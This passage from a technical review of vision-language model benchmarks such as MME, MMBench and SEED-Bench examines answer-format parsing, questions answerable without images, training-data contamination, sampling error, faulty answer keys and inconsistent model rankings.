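Fu and colleagues argue that a good model should be able to follow an instruction as simple and common as "Please answer yes or no". This is reasonable, because a correct answer in the wrong form may be useless to a program that has to act on it. Duan and colleagues likewise score written replies throughout VLMEvalKit because that is closer to real use. But they offer a language model as a backup when exact matching fails, for both yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. An MME score from the toolkit may therefore include credit for replies that MME's own rule would mark wrong.

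The argument against counting format is that a score combining format and accuracy hides why a model failed. On MMBench, the script could read over 99% of OpenFlamingo v2's replies, yet the model did no better than chance. VisualGLM often failed to follow the format but got many answers right. A developer would need to fix different problems in the two models.

The format of a reply also depends on the prompt. The script could parse 86% of MiniGPT-4's replies on MMBench, while in ReForm-Eval the model gave an option letter every time, even without an example. If rewording the prompt fixes a model's format, there is little reason to treat its earlier format failures as a lack of visual ability.

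It seems best to measure both abilities and report them separately. MMBench's accuracy figures before and after extraction do this with almost no extra work. *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in English and Arabic, uses both written answers and likelihood scoring to expose differences between the two. ChEF tests instruction following separately by checking whether a model's output changes as it should when the instructions assign natural, neutral or unnatural labels to the answers.

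Answer format is a smaller problem for newer models, but it hasn't disappeared. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese multiple-choice benchmark with images, the researchers could extract a valid option from an average of 99.33% of replies by proprietary models and 95.07% by open ones. They conclude that format is not a meaningful source of failures. That is fair for most of the 15 models, but Llama-4-Maverick gave no readable option in almost 23% of its replies.

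## Whether the image is needed and whether the answers were in the training data

A correct answer to a question about an image doesn't show that the model used the image. Researchers often group several such problems under "contamination" or "leakage", but each affects a score differently.

In the simplest case, a model can answer a question from its text or from general knowledge, without using the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced the MMStar benchmark, gives two examples from existing tests: "What is the capital of Nebraska?" and "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" A high score on such questions reflects knowledge or reading comprehension rather than vision.

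A model's training data may also have contained the test question and its answer. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) deliberately added 1,340 ScienceQA test questions to the training data of LLaVA-1.5, and its accuracy on the test rose from 61.4% to about 70%. In such cases, a high score partly measures memory and overstates how well the model would do on new questions.

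Sometimes the training data contained the test images or other questions of the same type, but not the answers. Many models had trained on the COCO photographs that MME asks about, and GVT had trained on GVTBench's question templates. These models still have to work out the answers, so a high score is evidence of ability, although they may do worse on unfamiliar material. Training on similar questions can also raise scores much less than training on the test questions themselves. When Song and colleagues added 2,000 questions from ScienceQA's training set instead of its test set, accuracy rose by 2.9 points instead of 9.

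### Running the models without images

The MMStar team gave 22 language models the questions and options from six benchmarks, but no images. They tested each model with and without two worked examples in the prompt; the examples made refusals less common. They also ran 16 MLLMs with and without the images. To remove the images, they left out the image tokens for most models and used a plain grey picture for the two that needed one.

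Of the five early benchmarks, the study includes only MMBench. The table shows scores for Qwen1.5-72B, a language model that cannot process images, and for GPT-4V. Qwen's prompt included two examples.

| Benchmark | Random choice | Qwen1.5-72B, text only | GPT-4V without images | GPT-4V with images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMBench (dev) | 0.0 | 21.1 | 17.6 | 69.6 |
| MMMU | 22.1 | 42.4 | 45.1 | 53.6 |
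| ScienceQA | 24.2 | 70.1 | 68.2 | 81.4 |
| AI2D | 23.8 | 60.9 | 62.5 | 75.3 |
| SEED-Bench (images) | 24.3 | 40.7 | 28.4 | 71.6 |
| MathVista | 17.9 | 26.3 | 25.4 | 44.7 |

MMBench's random-choice score of 0.0 implies that the team rotated the answer options. Even under that strict rule, Qwen answered about a fifth of the questions correctly without the images.

The study also tested ScienceQA and AI2D, which are LAMM's two question-answering datasets. For 57.2% of the ScienceQA questions and 46.2% of the AI2D questions, at least six of eight large language models answered correctly from the text alone. If all eight had been guessing among four options, at least six would have been right on fewer than 1 question in 200. LAMM's scores on these datasets are therefore poor evidence of visual ability. The team did not test MME, GVTBench or LVLM-eHub.

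### How the team chose 1,500 questions

To build MMStar, the team started with 22,401 questions from the six benchmarks. They kept the 11,607 that no more than two of the eight language models had answered correctly. They then sorted these by how many of the 16 MLLMs could answer them, and three experts chose 1,500 that required the image, 250 for each of six abilities.

The first filter probably removed many good questions too, because if eight models guess at random among four options, three or more will be right 32% of the time. This does no harm when the aim is to collect a small set of good questions, but the 48% of questions removed is not an estimate of how many were answerable without the image.

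Text-only models scored close to or below chance on MMStar. This was partly inevitable, because eight of the 22 models had been used to filter its questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairer test, in which Qwen2-7B, a model not used in the filtering, scored 24.2%, about the same as random choice.

### Multimodal gain and multimodal leakage

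The MMStar team also proposed two measures. Let $S_v$ be an MLLM's score with images, $S_{wv}$ its score without them, and $S_t$ the score of the language model it was built from, before any training on images. Then

$$\text{multimodal gain} = S_v - S_{wv}$$

$$\text{multimodal leakage} = \max(0,\; S_{wv} - S_t)$$

On MMBench, InternLM-XComposer2 scored 79.6 with images and 26.2 without, and its language model alone scored 8.9. Its gain from images is 79.6 − 26.2 = 53.4 points, and its leakage is 26.2 − 8.9 = 17.3 points. The second figure is called leakage because, if training on images improves a model's answers when it has no image, the training data may have included the test questions.

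The leakage figure can mislead, because a language model may refuse to answer questions about a missing picture, which lowers its score and raises the leakage. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.1% on SEED-Bench, well below chance. GPT-4V scored 28.4% without images, so its leakage was the difference, 18.3 points. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 26.8%, which would have reduced the leakage to 1.6 points.

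The gaps also shrink in the team's most striking cases. Averaged over the six benchmarks, Sphinx-X-MoE and Monkey-Chat scored about 14 points higher without images than their language models did. The gaps fall to 5.0 and 4.1 points when the language models are given two examples. The examples may have done more than reduce refusals and fix the answer format, so this correction could go too far. But much of the apparent leakage probably came from differences in how often the models gave a usable answer.

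Refusals explain less of InternLM-XComposer2's result, since the same correction lowers its leakage only from 17.3 to 14.8 points. The remaining leakage doesn't prove that the model was trained on MMBench, because a model trained on millions of captions learns what photographs usually contain, which would improve its guesses about pictures it isn't shown.

The measure can also miss leakage. If the language model's own training text included the test questions, $S_t$ rises along with $S_{wv}$ and the difference stays small. Song and colleagues conclude that some contamination starts in the language model's training. Removing the image can also make an MLLM worse at questions that don't need one. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), LLaVA scored lower than Vicuna, its language model, on text-only exam questions.

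MMBench had the highest average gain from images of the seven benchmarks compared, at 50.1 points. The MMStar paper takes this as a sign that the models' training data covered similar subjects. But part of the gain comes from rotating the answer options, which removes lucky guesses that would otherwise raise the score without images more than the score with them. Without rotation, the same difference in knowledge would give a gain of about 38 points on four-option questions, not far above SEED-Bench's 33.7.

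### What GPT-4's 2.9% owes to the filter

In version 1.1 of MMBench, Liu and colleagues added a filter for questions that don't need the image. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Qwen-Max tried to answer every question from the text alone, repeating each question with the answer choices in rotated positions. When enough of the models answered correctly, a person checked the question and removed it if it was unsuitable. The paper gives the threshold as more than half of the models in one place and more than two in another, which would mean all three.

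GPT-4 then scored 2.9% on the test part without images. That score is low largely because of the scoring rule, since random guessing scores only 1% to 3% with rotation. The rule doesn't explain why GPT-4 did no better than guessing, though. The MMStar team also used rotation, apparently on the version from before the filter, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.2%. The fall from 12.2% to 2.9% is only a rough measure of the filter's effect, because the first score is for the dev part and the second is for the test part.

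The 2.9% figure probably makes the filter look better than it is. GPT-4 was one of the three models used to choose which questions to check, so the filter was especially likely to catch questions that GPT-4 could answer. The filter can also miss questions whose wording gives only a partial clue. If the wording raises the chance of a right answer from 25% to 70% on each pass, a model will be right on all four passes only 24% of the time, so the filter will usually keep the question.

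A better check would be to run version 1.1 without images on MLLMs that were not used in the filtering. On the earlier version, InternLM-XComposer2 scored 26.2% without images, higher than any text-only model.

### New questions about old images

For MME, Fu and colleagues instead wrote new questions by hand, often about public images, to keep the answers out of the training data. In *Cambrian-1*, Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) later measured how much MME depends on its images. They trained MLLMs with 23 image encoders and tested them with and without images. On ScienceQA, MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, the average score differed by less than 5 points between the two conditions. On MME's perception tasks, the models did worse than random guessing without images.

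Tong and colleagues took this result as a sign that MME requires vision. It shows that these models got little help from the text. But yes-bias would also produce a score below chance on MME, so the result doesn't show that the questions contain no clues. For example, a model could learn to exploit the artwork question that NaturalBench criticised, because the answer was nearly always yes.

Liu and colleagues also tried their own quality checks on MME and found unsuitable questions, but they show only examples and give no count.

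### Reused datasets and hidden answers

LAMM and LVLM-eHub reuse public datasets, without MMBench's filter or MME's new questions. GVTBench also reuses public datasets for question answering and captions. Developers could have picked up the test items by accident when collecting training data from the internet, or trained on the same datasets deliberately, as InstructBLIP's developers did with some of those in LVLM-eHub.

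Rotating the options doesn't eliminate the advantage a model gets from training on the test questions. When Song and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on ScienceQA test questions, its accuracy rose by 9.0 points with the options in their original order and by 5.9 points after shuffling. The model had apparently learned the content of many answers as well as their letters.

The team got a different result with captions when it trained the model on 1,000 items from NoCaps, a captioning dataset that LVLM-eHub also uses, and then asked it to fill in missing words. The model's score rose by 5.2 points on the original captions but by only 1.1 on paraphrases, so it had mostly learned the exact wording. CIDEr gives higher scores for exact wording, which could make caption scores on LVLM-eHub and GVTBench especially sensitive to leakage.

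Song and colleagues also use the drop after shuffling to look for contamination in models whose training data is unknown. They report it in both open and proprietary models, but the smaller drops are weak evidence. On 2,000 ScienceQA training questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by 1.1 points, which they class as minor contamination. Shuffling changed 12.7% of its answers from right to wrong and 11.6% from wrong to right. With that many changes, even a 2-point drop could easily be chance.

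MMBench hides its test answers, which prevents developers from accidentally training on them, but a developer could still have people or a strong model answer the public questions and train on the results. Most of the images come from the internet and may already be in the training data. Hiding the answers also doesn't prevent a model from answering some questions from the text alone, without the image.

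### Clues that models can learn

Running a model without images shows which questions it can already answer, but not which it could learn to answer. Brown and colleagues test the latter by training a text-only model on part of a benchmark. They divide the questions into five groups, train Qwen2-7B on the questions and answers in four, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test group once. If training improves the model's score, the benchmark has patterns that a model can use in place of the images.

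| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains generate their questions from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, and books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them. Tong and colleagues created CV-Bench because they thought existing tests measured vision poorly, and they inspected every question by hand.

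MMMU's questions have few patterns for a model to learn, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones correctly without the images, probably from general knowledge.

Of the five early benchmarks, GVTBench seems the easiest to answer from learned patterns instead of the image. Its object questions come from templates, and most of the correct counts for its COCO images are small. GVT trained on questions in the same form, so some of its lead in counting could come from having learned which numbers are likely. Testing GVT without images would show how much.

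### Newer models without images

Frontier models can still answer many benchmark questions without images. When *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Guessing accounts for part of the accuracy they kept. A model that scores 80% with images and 25% by guessing among four options without them would keep 31% of its accuracy.

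The models often described the missing image as if it were there. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell. A filter that uses such a prompt may therefore miss questions that a model can answer when it isn't told that the image is missing.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation for this behaviour. If most answers in the training data follow from the question alone, a model that ignores the image makes almost as few errors in training as one that uses it. Without an image, such a model answers as if it had been shown the most likely one. Across the ten subject areas tested, the image added between 1.2 and 77.3 points to accuracy.

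In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) checked 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Five recent models answered each question eight times without its image, scoring 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. The team removed 40.7% of the questions because the models answered them correctly too often this way. Questions can be written to depend more on the image. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1% and 10% without images.

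The audits by Song, Brown, Asadi, Yuan and their colleagues don't include MME or MMBench. The best measurements for those two benchmarks are still from 2024, on models that are now old.

### When general knowledge is a fair way to answer

A model may be able to answer questions without the image even if the test is sound and the model isn't contaminated. On *VMMU*, the Vietnamese exam benchmark, proprietary models averaged 51.47% without the images, while guessing would get 25.92%. The researchers attribute this to ordinary test-taking, such as eliminating options and using knowledge of the subject, rather than to contamination. Removing the images still lowered accuracy by 21 points. Brown and colleagues let a benchmark's designer decide whether to rewrite a question that contains a text clue, change the mix of answers, or accept the bias.

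This is a reasonable defence when knowledge helps a model interpret the picture. To answer an MMBench question about what a tool is for, a model has to recognise the tool and know its use. The defence is weaker when a model relies on knowledge instead of the picture, because it will then be wrong whenever the picture is unusual. Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that they had not supplied. It often named a disease, and its diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

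Text clues may affect models' ranking less than their scores. When Yuan and colleagues removed questions that were answerable without the image, too easy or faulty, the ranking of 27 models stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the models' average score fell by about 20%, so the original questions had overstated their visual ability. The high correlation was likely because the models ranged from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and models with similar scores could still have changed places.

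## Small samples, wrong labels and scores near the maximum

Developers often compare models whose scores are only a point or two apart. A gap that small can come from which questions happened to be in the test, or from mistakes in its answer key.

### How far chance can move a score

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its team could have asked. If a model would get a share $p$ of all such questions right, its score on $n$ of them has a standard error of

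$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The score will fall within about two standard errors of $p$ in 95% of samples. For an MMBench ability with 125 questions and a model that gets 60% right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{125}} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for other sets of questions, again at 60%.

| Set of questions | Questions | Standard error | 95% margin |
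| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One MMBench ability, test part only | about 75 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| One MMBench ability, both parts | 125 | 4.4 | 8.6 |
| One SEED-Bench ability, on average | about 1,600 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Whole MMBench test part | about 1,930 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Whole SEED-Bench | 19,242 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

MMBench's minimum of 125 questions per ability covers the dev and test parts together. If every ability is split between the two parts in the same proportion, an ability with the minimum has about 75 test questions. With that few, a gap of up to 16 points between two equally good models would not be unusual, and across 20 abilities, about one should show a larger gap by chance. The overall score varies much less by chance than the ability scores, although MMBench was built mainly to provide the ability scores.

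### Two questions about the same image

The formula assumes that each answer is independent of the others. MME's questions come in pairs, so a photograph that is hard to make out may cost a model both answers, while a model that always says yes will get exactly one right. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two marks for an image, the standard error of accuracy over $N$ images is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1+\rho)}{2N}}$$

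GIT2 and Otter each got 36 of the 60 position questions right, which would give a standard error of 6.3 points if the answers were independent. GIT2's marks on the two questions in each pair were almost uncorrelated, and its standard error is 6.4 points. Otter usually got one answer in a pair right and the other wrong, so its standard error is only 4.9 points. PandaGPT always got exactly one right, so the formula gives zero. This means only that new pairs of questions would produce the same 50%, which is useless as a measure of PandaGPT's vision.

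The MME score also includes accuracy+, so it is easier to work with images than with questions. An image is worth 200 points if both answers are right, 50 if one is and 0 if neither is, and the subtask score is the average over the images. GIT2's 30 position images split 11, 14 and 5:

$$\frac{11 \times 200 + 14 \times 50}{30} \approx 96.7 \qquad SE \approx \frac{80.6}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 14.7$$

The 80.6 is the standard deviation of the image scores. GIT2's score therefore has a margin of error of about 29 points either way, so its 10-point lead over Otter is very weak evidence that it is the better model.

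The perception total is less precise than one would expect from 1,057 images, because the five smallest subtasks contribute most of the sampling error. A model that got both answers right for 70% of the images in every subtask, and one right for another 20%, would score 1,500 with a standard error of about 36 points. In the 2023 ranking, only 37 points separated second place from fifth.

### Two models on the same questions

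Comparing two published scores as if they came from separate tests wastes information. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and a test that happens to contain many of them lowers both scores together. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the gap. If these make up a share $d$ of the test, and the gap is $g$, the standard error of the gap is

$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}}$$

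On MMBench's test part, LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 66.9% and LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 63.4%. If their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 45% of the questions. The 3.5-point gap would then have a standard error of 1.5 points and barely exceed its margin of error of 3.0. But the two models share an encoder and most of their training, so they probably fail on many of the same questions. If exactly one is right on only 15% of the questions, the standard error falls to 0.9 points and the 13B model's lead is clear.

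This calculation needs each model's mark on each question. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* that evaluation software already produces these records, but leaderboards reduce them to one score. Publishing the records would take almost no extra work and would let readers test small gaps properly.

### What more questions fix

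Li and colleagues criticize MME and MMBench as too small to give stable results, so they built SEED-Bench, which has 19,242 multiple-choice questions on 12 abilities, nine about images and three about video. For the image questions, several vision models described each picture's contents, objects and text, and ChatGPT or GPT-4 used these descriptions to write questions with four options. Li and colleagues then removed the questions that language models could answer without the picture, and people chose the correct option for the rest.

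The criticism is fair for single abilities and for MME's small subtasks, but it is weaker for MMBench's overall score, because a 2-point margin of error was small compared with the gaps between most 2023 models.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, found that most benchmarks have more questions than they need to rank models. They ranked models on random samples of questions from 18 benchmarks, including MME and MMBench, and compared the results with rankings from the full sets. On average, half the questions were enough for the two rankings to correlate above 0.95. Ranking the 50 strongest models took more questions than ranking the 50 weakest, and predicting scores to a similar standard took over 90% of the questions.

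These results make small benchmarks look more reliable than they are, because each sample is part of the full set and chance errors in the sample also affect the ranking it is compared with. The experiment shows that half a benchmark can reproduce the ranking from the whole, but that ranking may be wrong for models with close scores.

The same study found that the 50 weakest models ranked in a similar order on different MMBench abilities, while the order of the 50 strongest varied more between abilities. Zhang's team attribute this to strong models differing more in what they do well. Sampling error could have the same effect, because strong models' scores are closer together and an error of several points can easily reorder them. Testing each ability with more questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

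Choosing better questions can improve a test more than adding questions. *DatBench* measures how well each question separates strong models from weak ones by correlating the marks on that question with the models' overall performance. In its document-reading tests, the best 40% of questions kept about 90% of the total separating power. Weaker models did better than stronger ones on some questions, and adding those made the test worse.

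Adding questions also doesn't correct errors in the answer key. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a larger set of questions made in the same way will only give a more precise estimate of the distorted score.

### What a wrong answer key does

Suppose a share $w$ of the questions have a wrong key. A model answers a share $a$ of the sound questions correctly, and on the faulty ones its answer matches the wrong key a share $m$ of the time. Its score is

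$$S = (1-w)a + wm$$

A perfect model never matches a wrong key, so with $w = 5\%$ it scores 95%. A weaker model can then overtake a stronger one:

| Model | Right on sound questions | Matches wrong keys | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger | 97% | 0% | 92.2% |
| Weaker | 95% | 50% | 92.8% |

The weaker model might match wrong answer keys because it makes the same mistakes as the annotators or learned from data with the same errors. If 5% of the keys are wrong, they cannot reverse the ranking of two models that score 60% and 40% on the correctly labelled questions, because the difference between the models is too large. Wrong keys matter most when models have high and similar scores.

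Correcting wrong labels can raise some models' scores far more than others'. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports new labels for the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. Correcting them raised the scores of MLLMs by 5% to 6%, but raised those of models trained specifically for the task by at most 1.2%. The specifically trained models may have learned some of the original annotators' habits.

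In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) corrected the labels in POPE, the object hallucination test that LVLM-eHub uses, and found that model rankings changed notably. POPE and GVTBench's COCO questions both take their answers from COCO's object labels, so the GVTBench questions could contain the same kind of error.

### Errors that MMBench's filter misses

To find faulty questions for version 1.1 of MMBench, Liu and colleagues used five MLLMs: GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision, Qwen-VL-Max, InternLM-XComposer2 and LLaVA-1.5 (13B). If none of the models got a question right under every rotation of the options, a person checked the question and removed it if it was faulty.

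Rotation makes this filter much more effective. If all five models guessed at random among four options in a single pass, there would be a 76% chance that at least one matched a wrong key and the question stayed in the test. With rotation, the chance is 2%. But models don't guess at random, and a faulty question stays in the test if even one model consistently makes the same mistake as the annotator. A question with two acceptable answers also stays in if any model consistently picks the one in the key.

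Two errors that survived are easy to verify. One question asks where Ukraine lies in relation to the Black Sea, and the key gives east instead of north. Another asks for the error rate of a system called DSN in a table, and the key gives 8.81, the figure from the row above, instead of 8.22. A model that read the wrong row would have matched the key, though the person checking could also have missed the mistake.

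In a newer check, Yuan and colleagues flagged questions that every model got wrong, as well as those where most answers disagreed with the key, where the models split between options, or where a program often failed to extract an answer. These rules selected 5,477 of 8,831 questions for review by five MLLMs and then by people. Because they flag so many questions, the rules are mainly useful for choosing what to inspect and provide little evidence of how many keys are wrong.

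An answer key may be right even when every model disagrees with it. Degtiarev and colleagues found that on 134 of MMStar's 1,500 questions, every model with a readable answer chose the same option and the key gave another. But when two of their three models were both wrong according to the key, the two chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% when the team shuffled the questions. The models may make the same mistakes, or the keys may be wrong, and only a person looking at the image can tell which. Agreement is even weaker evidence on yes-or-no tests like MME, because three models that guess at random will all give the same answer a quarter of the time.

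### How many questions are faulty?

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Information Density Principle for MLLM Benchmarks*, took 1,000 random questions from each of 19 benchmarks. They counted a question as hard if GPT-4o, InternVL-2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL jointly got it wrong or could not clearly decide between two options. Five doctoral students then checked the hard questions for faults. The paper reports faults as a share of the hard questions, but the counts below are converted to faults per 1,000 sampled questions.

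| Benchmark | Hard questions | Faulty questions | Of these, another option was right | Of these, several options were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MME | 206 | 108 | 96 | 12 |
| MMBench 1.0 | 157 | 91 | 27 | 59 |
| MMBench 1.1 | 172 | 53 | 17 | 34 |
| SEED-Bench | 320 | 107 | 61 | 22 |

The remaining faulty questions had no correct option. SEED-Bench had about 23 of these per 1,000, perhaps because a language model wrote its options from descriptions that could contain mistakes. SEED-Bench is large enough to have a margin of error of less than a point, but about a tenth of its questions are faulty.

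MMBench improved between versions. The number of faulty questions found fell from 91 to 53, a drop too large for sampling error to explain, which suggests that the filter helped. Two members of the MMBench team worked on this audit, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat it.

MME's errors are more serious because most are plainly wrong answer keys. A single wrong key also makes a perfect model lose 150 of the 200 points for an image. If the 96 errors per 1,000 questions all fell on different images, a perfect model would average about 171 points per image. The errors cannot be spread evenly over the subtasks, though, since five models scored 195 on existence in 2023. They may be concentrated in subtasks such as scenes and artworks, where the correct category is often less obvious.

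These counts could be too low, because the students did not check the easy questions for wrong keys that matched the models' answers. The counts also depend on how strict the judges are. *Annotation-Efficient Vision-Language Model Adaptation to the Polish Language Using the LLaVA Framework* (2026) lists the problems found across all 1,292 questions of the MMBench 1.1 dev part, which its team adapted into Polish. The table of problems adds up to 48 questions, or 3.7%, although the text gives 3.56%. Only four had a plainly wrong key, while another four had no right option and eight had more than one. The list also includes three questions with unfortunate wording and eight whose best answer has a small inaccuracy. A good model should still get those 11 right, and leaving them out reduces the count to 37 questions, or 2.9%.

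The two audits of version 1.1 suggest that roughly 3% to 5% of its questions are faulty. A model that always saw and reasoned correctly would probably score between 95% and 100%, because it would still match the answer key on some of the ambiguous questions.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

MMBench scores have risen a great deal, though changes in version and marking make the rise hard to measure exactly. These are results on the dev part:

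| Results published | Version | Model | One pass | With rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1.0 | InstructBLIP | 61.3 | 36.0 |
| 2023 | 1.0 | LLaVA | 56.1 | 38.7 |
| April 2024 | 1.1 | LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 75.8 | 67.2 |
| April 2024 | 1.1 | GPT-4V | 85.1 | 74.3 |
| April 2024 | 1.1 | InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8 | 79.1 |
| February 2026 | 1.1 | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 80.6 | – |
| February 2026 | 1.1 | Pixtral (12B) | 84.3 | – |

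The 2026 results come from the Polish project and cover small open models released in 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show how well the best models of 2026 would do. A model with 12 billion parameters matched GPT-4V's single-pass score to within 0.8 points, a difference well within sampling error.

The 2025 audit shows more clearly how close strong models had come to the maximum. The joint answer of its three models was right on 90.0% of the MMBench 1.1 questions and 86.7% of the MME questions, where a question counted only if the models gave the same right answer in five runs. A joint answer is often better than a single model's, so these are not scores for GPT-4o or either of the others. On MME, the models missed 133 of the 1,000 questions, and the students found 96 wrong keys. If most of those wrong keys were among the misses, fewer than half of the models' apparent errors were real.

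Data leakage may explain part of the rise in scores, but the rise has the same effect on small gaps between models whatever its cause. If two models each score 90% on MMBench's test part and differ on 8% of the questions, the gap has a margin of about 1.3 points. Faulty questions could move the gap by another point or two if one model matches their answer keys more often. At that level, a lead of 5 points is still informative but a lead of 1 or 2 is not.

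*Annotation-Efficient Vision-Language Model Adaptation to the Polish Language Using the LLaVA Framework* treats differences of 2 or 3 points as often negligible, and *DatBench* gives a similar warning about gains of a few percent. The ranking at the top of MMBench was uncertain even in April 2024, when Qwen-VL-Max led GPT-4V by 1.1 points on the test part, with a standard error of up to 1.4.

MMBench is still in use, mainly where models are far from the maximum. The Polish team made it their main test of question answering, and their best model beat the better of two older LLaVA models by 9.6 points on the Polish version, far more than sampling or label errors would explain. DatBench also includes MMBench, but it uses *MME-RealWorld* instead of the original MME. MME-RealWorld has problems too, and DatBench's team discarded 42% of a group of spatial questions from it and one other benchmark,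 mostly because the images were too unclear to show the answer. MMGist, which Yuan's team designed to challenge models into 2027, takes questions from 18 benchmarks, but not from MME or MMBench.

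## How the same models rank under different protocols

MiniGPT-4 came second of eight models in a published ranking from LVLM-eHub's arena but last of 30 on MME perception. InstructBLIP led LVLM-eHub's dataset tests but came sixth in the arena. The arena's order was too unstable in June 2023 to show that people and benchmarks reward opposite qualities in a model. Experiments that changed only part of the protocol give better evidence.

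### The scores side by side

The table covers eight models that at least two of the five papers tested. The number in brackets is the model's rank among those with a score in that column. The dataset column averages the scores for LVLM-eHub's first five abilities and leaves out the household plans, which people rated. The MMBench scores are from the test part of the 2023 version, with rotation.

| Model | LVLM-eHub datasets | LVLM-eHub arena | MME perception | MMBench | GVTBench | LAMM, GPT metric |
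| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP | 0.960 (1) | 1003.7 (6) | 1,213 (4) | 33.9 (5) | – | – |
| BLIP-2 | 0.805 (2) | 949.4 (8) | 1,294 (2) | – | 62.5 (1) | – |
| LLaMA-Adapter V2 | 0.686 (3) | 1010.2 (4) | 1,328 (1) | 39.5 (3) | – | – |
| LLaVA | 0.630 (4) | 1009.7 (5) | – | 36.2 (4) | 42.2 (3) | 50.16 (1) |
| VPGTrans | 0.592 (5) | 974.3 (7) | 790 (6) | – | – | – |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.558 (6) | 1027.0 (1) | 967 (5) | 46.6 (2) | – | 41.88 (2) |
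| MiniGPT-4 | 0.552 (7) | 1021.3 (2) | 582 (7) | 23.0 (6) | 55.4 (2) | 7.28 (3) |
| Otter | 0.525 (8) | 1013.2 (3) | 1,292 (3) | 48.3 (1) | – | – |

A different model leads each of the six columns. Some of the disagreement may arise because different models share a name. LLaVA has no MME score here because the LLaVA in MME's late-2023 tables is almost certainly a later version. That version answered 81% of all MME questions correctly, while the original LLaVA did no better than guessing when Shi and colleagues ran MME in ChEF.

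The other names match more reliably across benchmarks, though some may still refer to different versions. MMBench's LLaMA-Adapter had the same sources of training data as LVLM-eHub's LLaMA-Adapter V2, and two members of the LVLM-eHub team supplied its MMBench results. MMBench lists Otter as "Otter-I", which may be a different version from LVLM-eHub's. Model size also complicates the comparison, because MME's tables don't give sizes for MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP. The MMBench scores above are for their 7B versions, and the 13B versions scored 42.3% and 43.1%, respectively.

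### An arena order that doesn't repeat

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same models. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then, when there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Seven models have both an arena rating and a usable MME perception score. Ranking these seven from 1 to 7 on each and adding up the squared differences gives 76, so

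$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 76}{7 \times 48} \approx -0.36$$

The coefficient of −0.36 suggests that the models people preferred tended to do worse on MME, but seven models are far too few to establish this. If the two rankings were unrelated, a coefficient at least this far from zero would still occur more than 40% of the time. With seven models, the coefficient would have to be above about 0.79 or below about −0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A coefficient of −0.36 would reach that level only with about 30 models.

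The coefficient is also sensitive to small changes in the data. BLIP-2 leads Otter on MME by less than 2 points out of 2,000, and swapping their MME ranks changes the coefficient to −0.21. Leaving out MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 makes it positive, at 0.30.

A bigger problem is that the arena's two published rankings, in *LVLM-eHub* and *VPGTrans*, have a correlation of only 0.05, so one barely helps predict the other. The next table shows what happens to four comparisons when the *VPGTrans* ranking replaces the *LVLM-eHub* one. "Wordiness" is the reverse of the conciseness ratings that 15 people gave the models' household plans.

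| Arena order compared with | Models | List in *LVLM-eHub* | List in *VPGTrans* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LVLM-eHub datasets | 8 | −0.69 | 0.12 |
| MME perception | 7 | −0.36 | −0.18 |
| MMBench | 6 | 0.31 | −0.49 |
| Wordiness | 8 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

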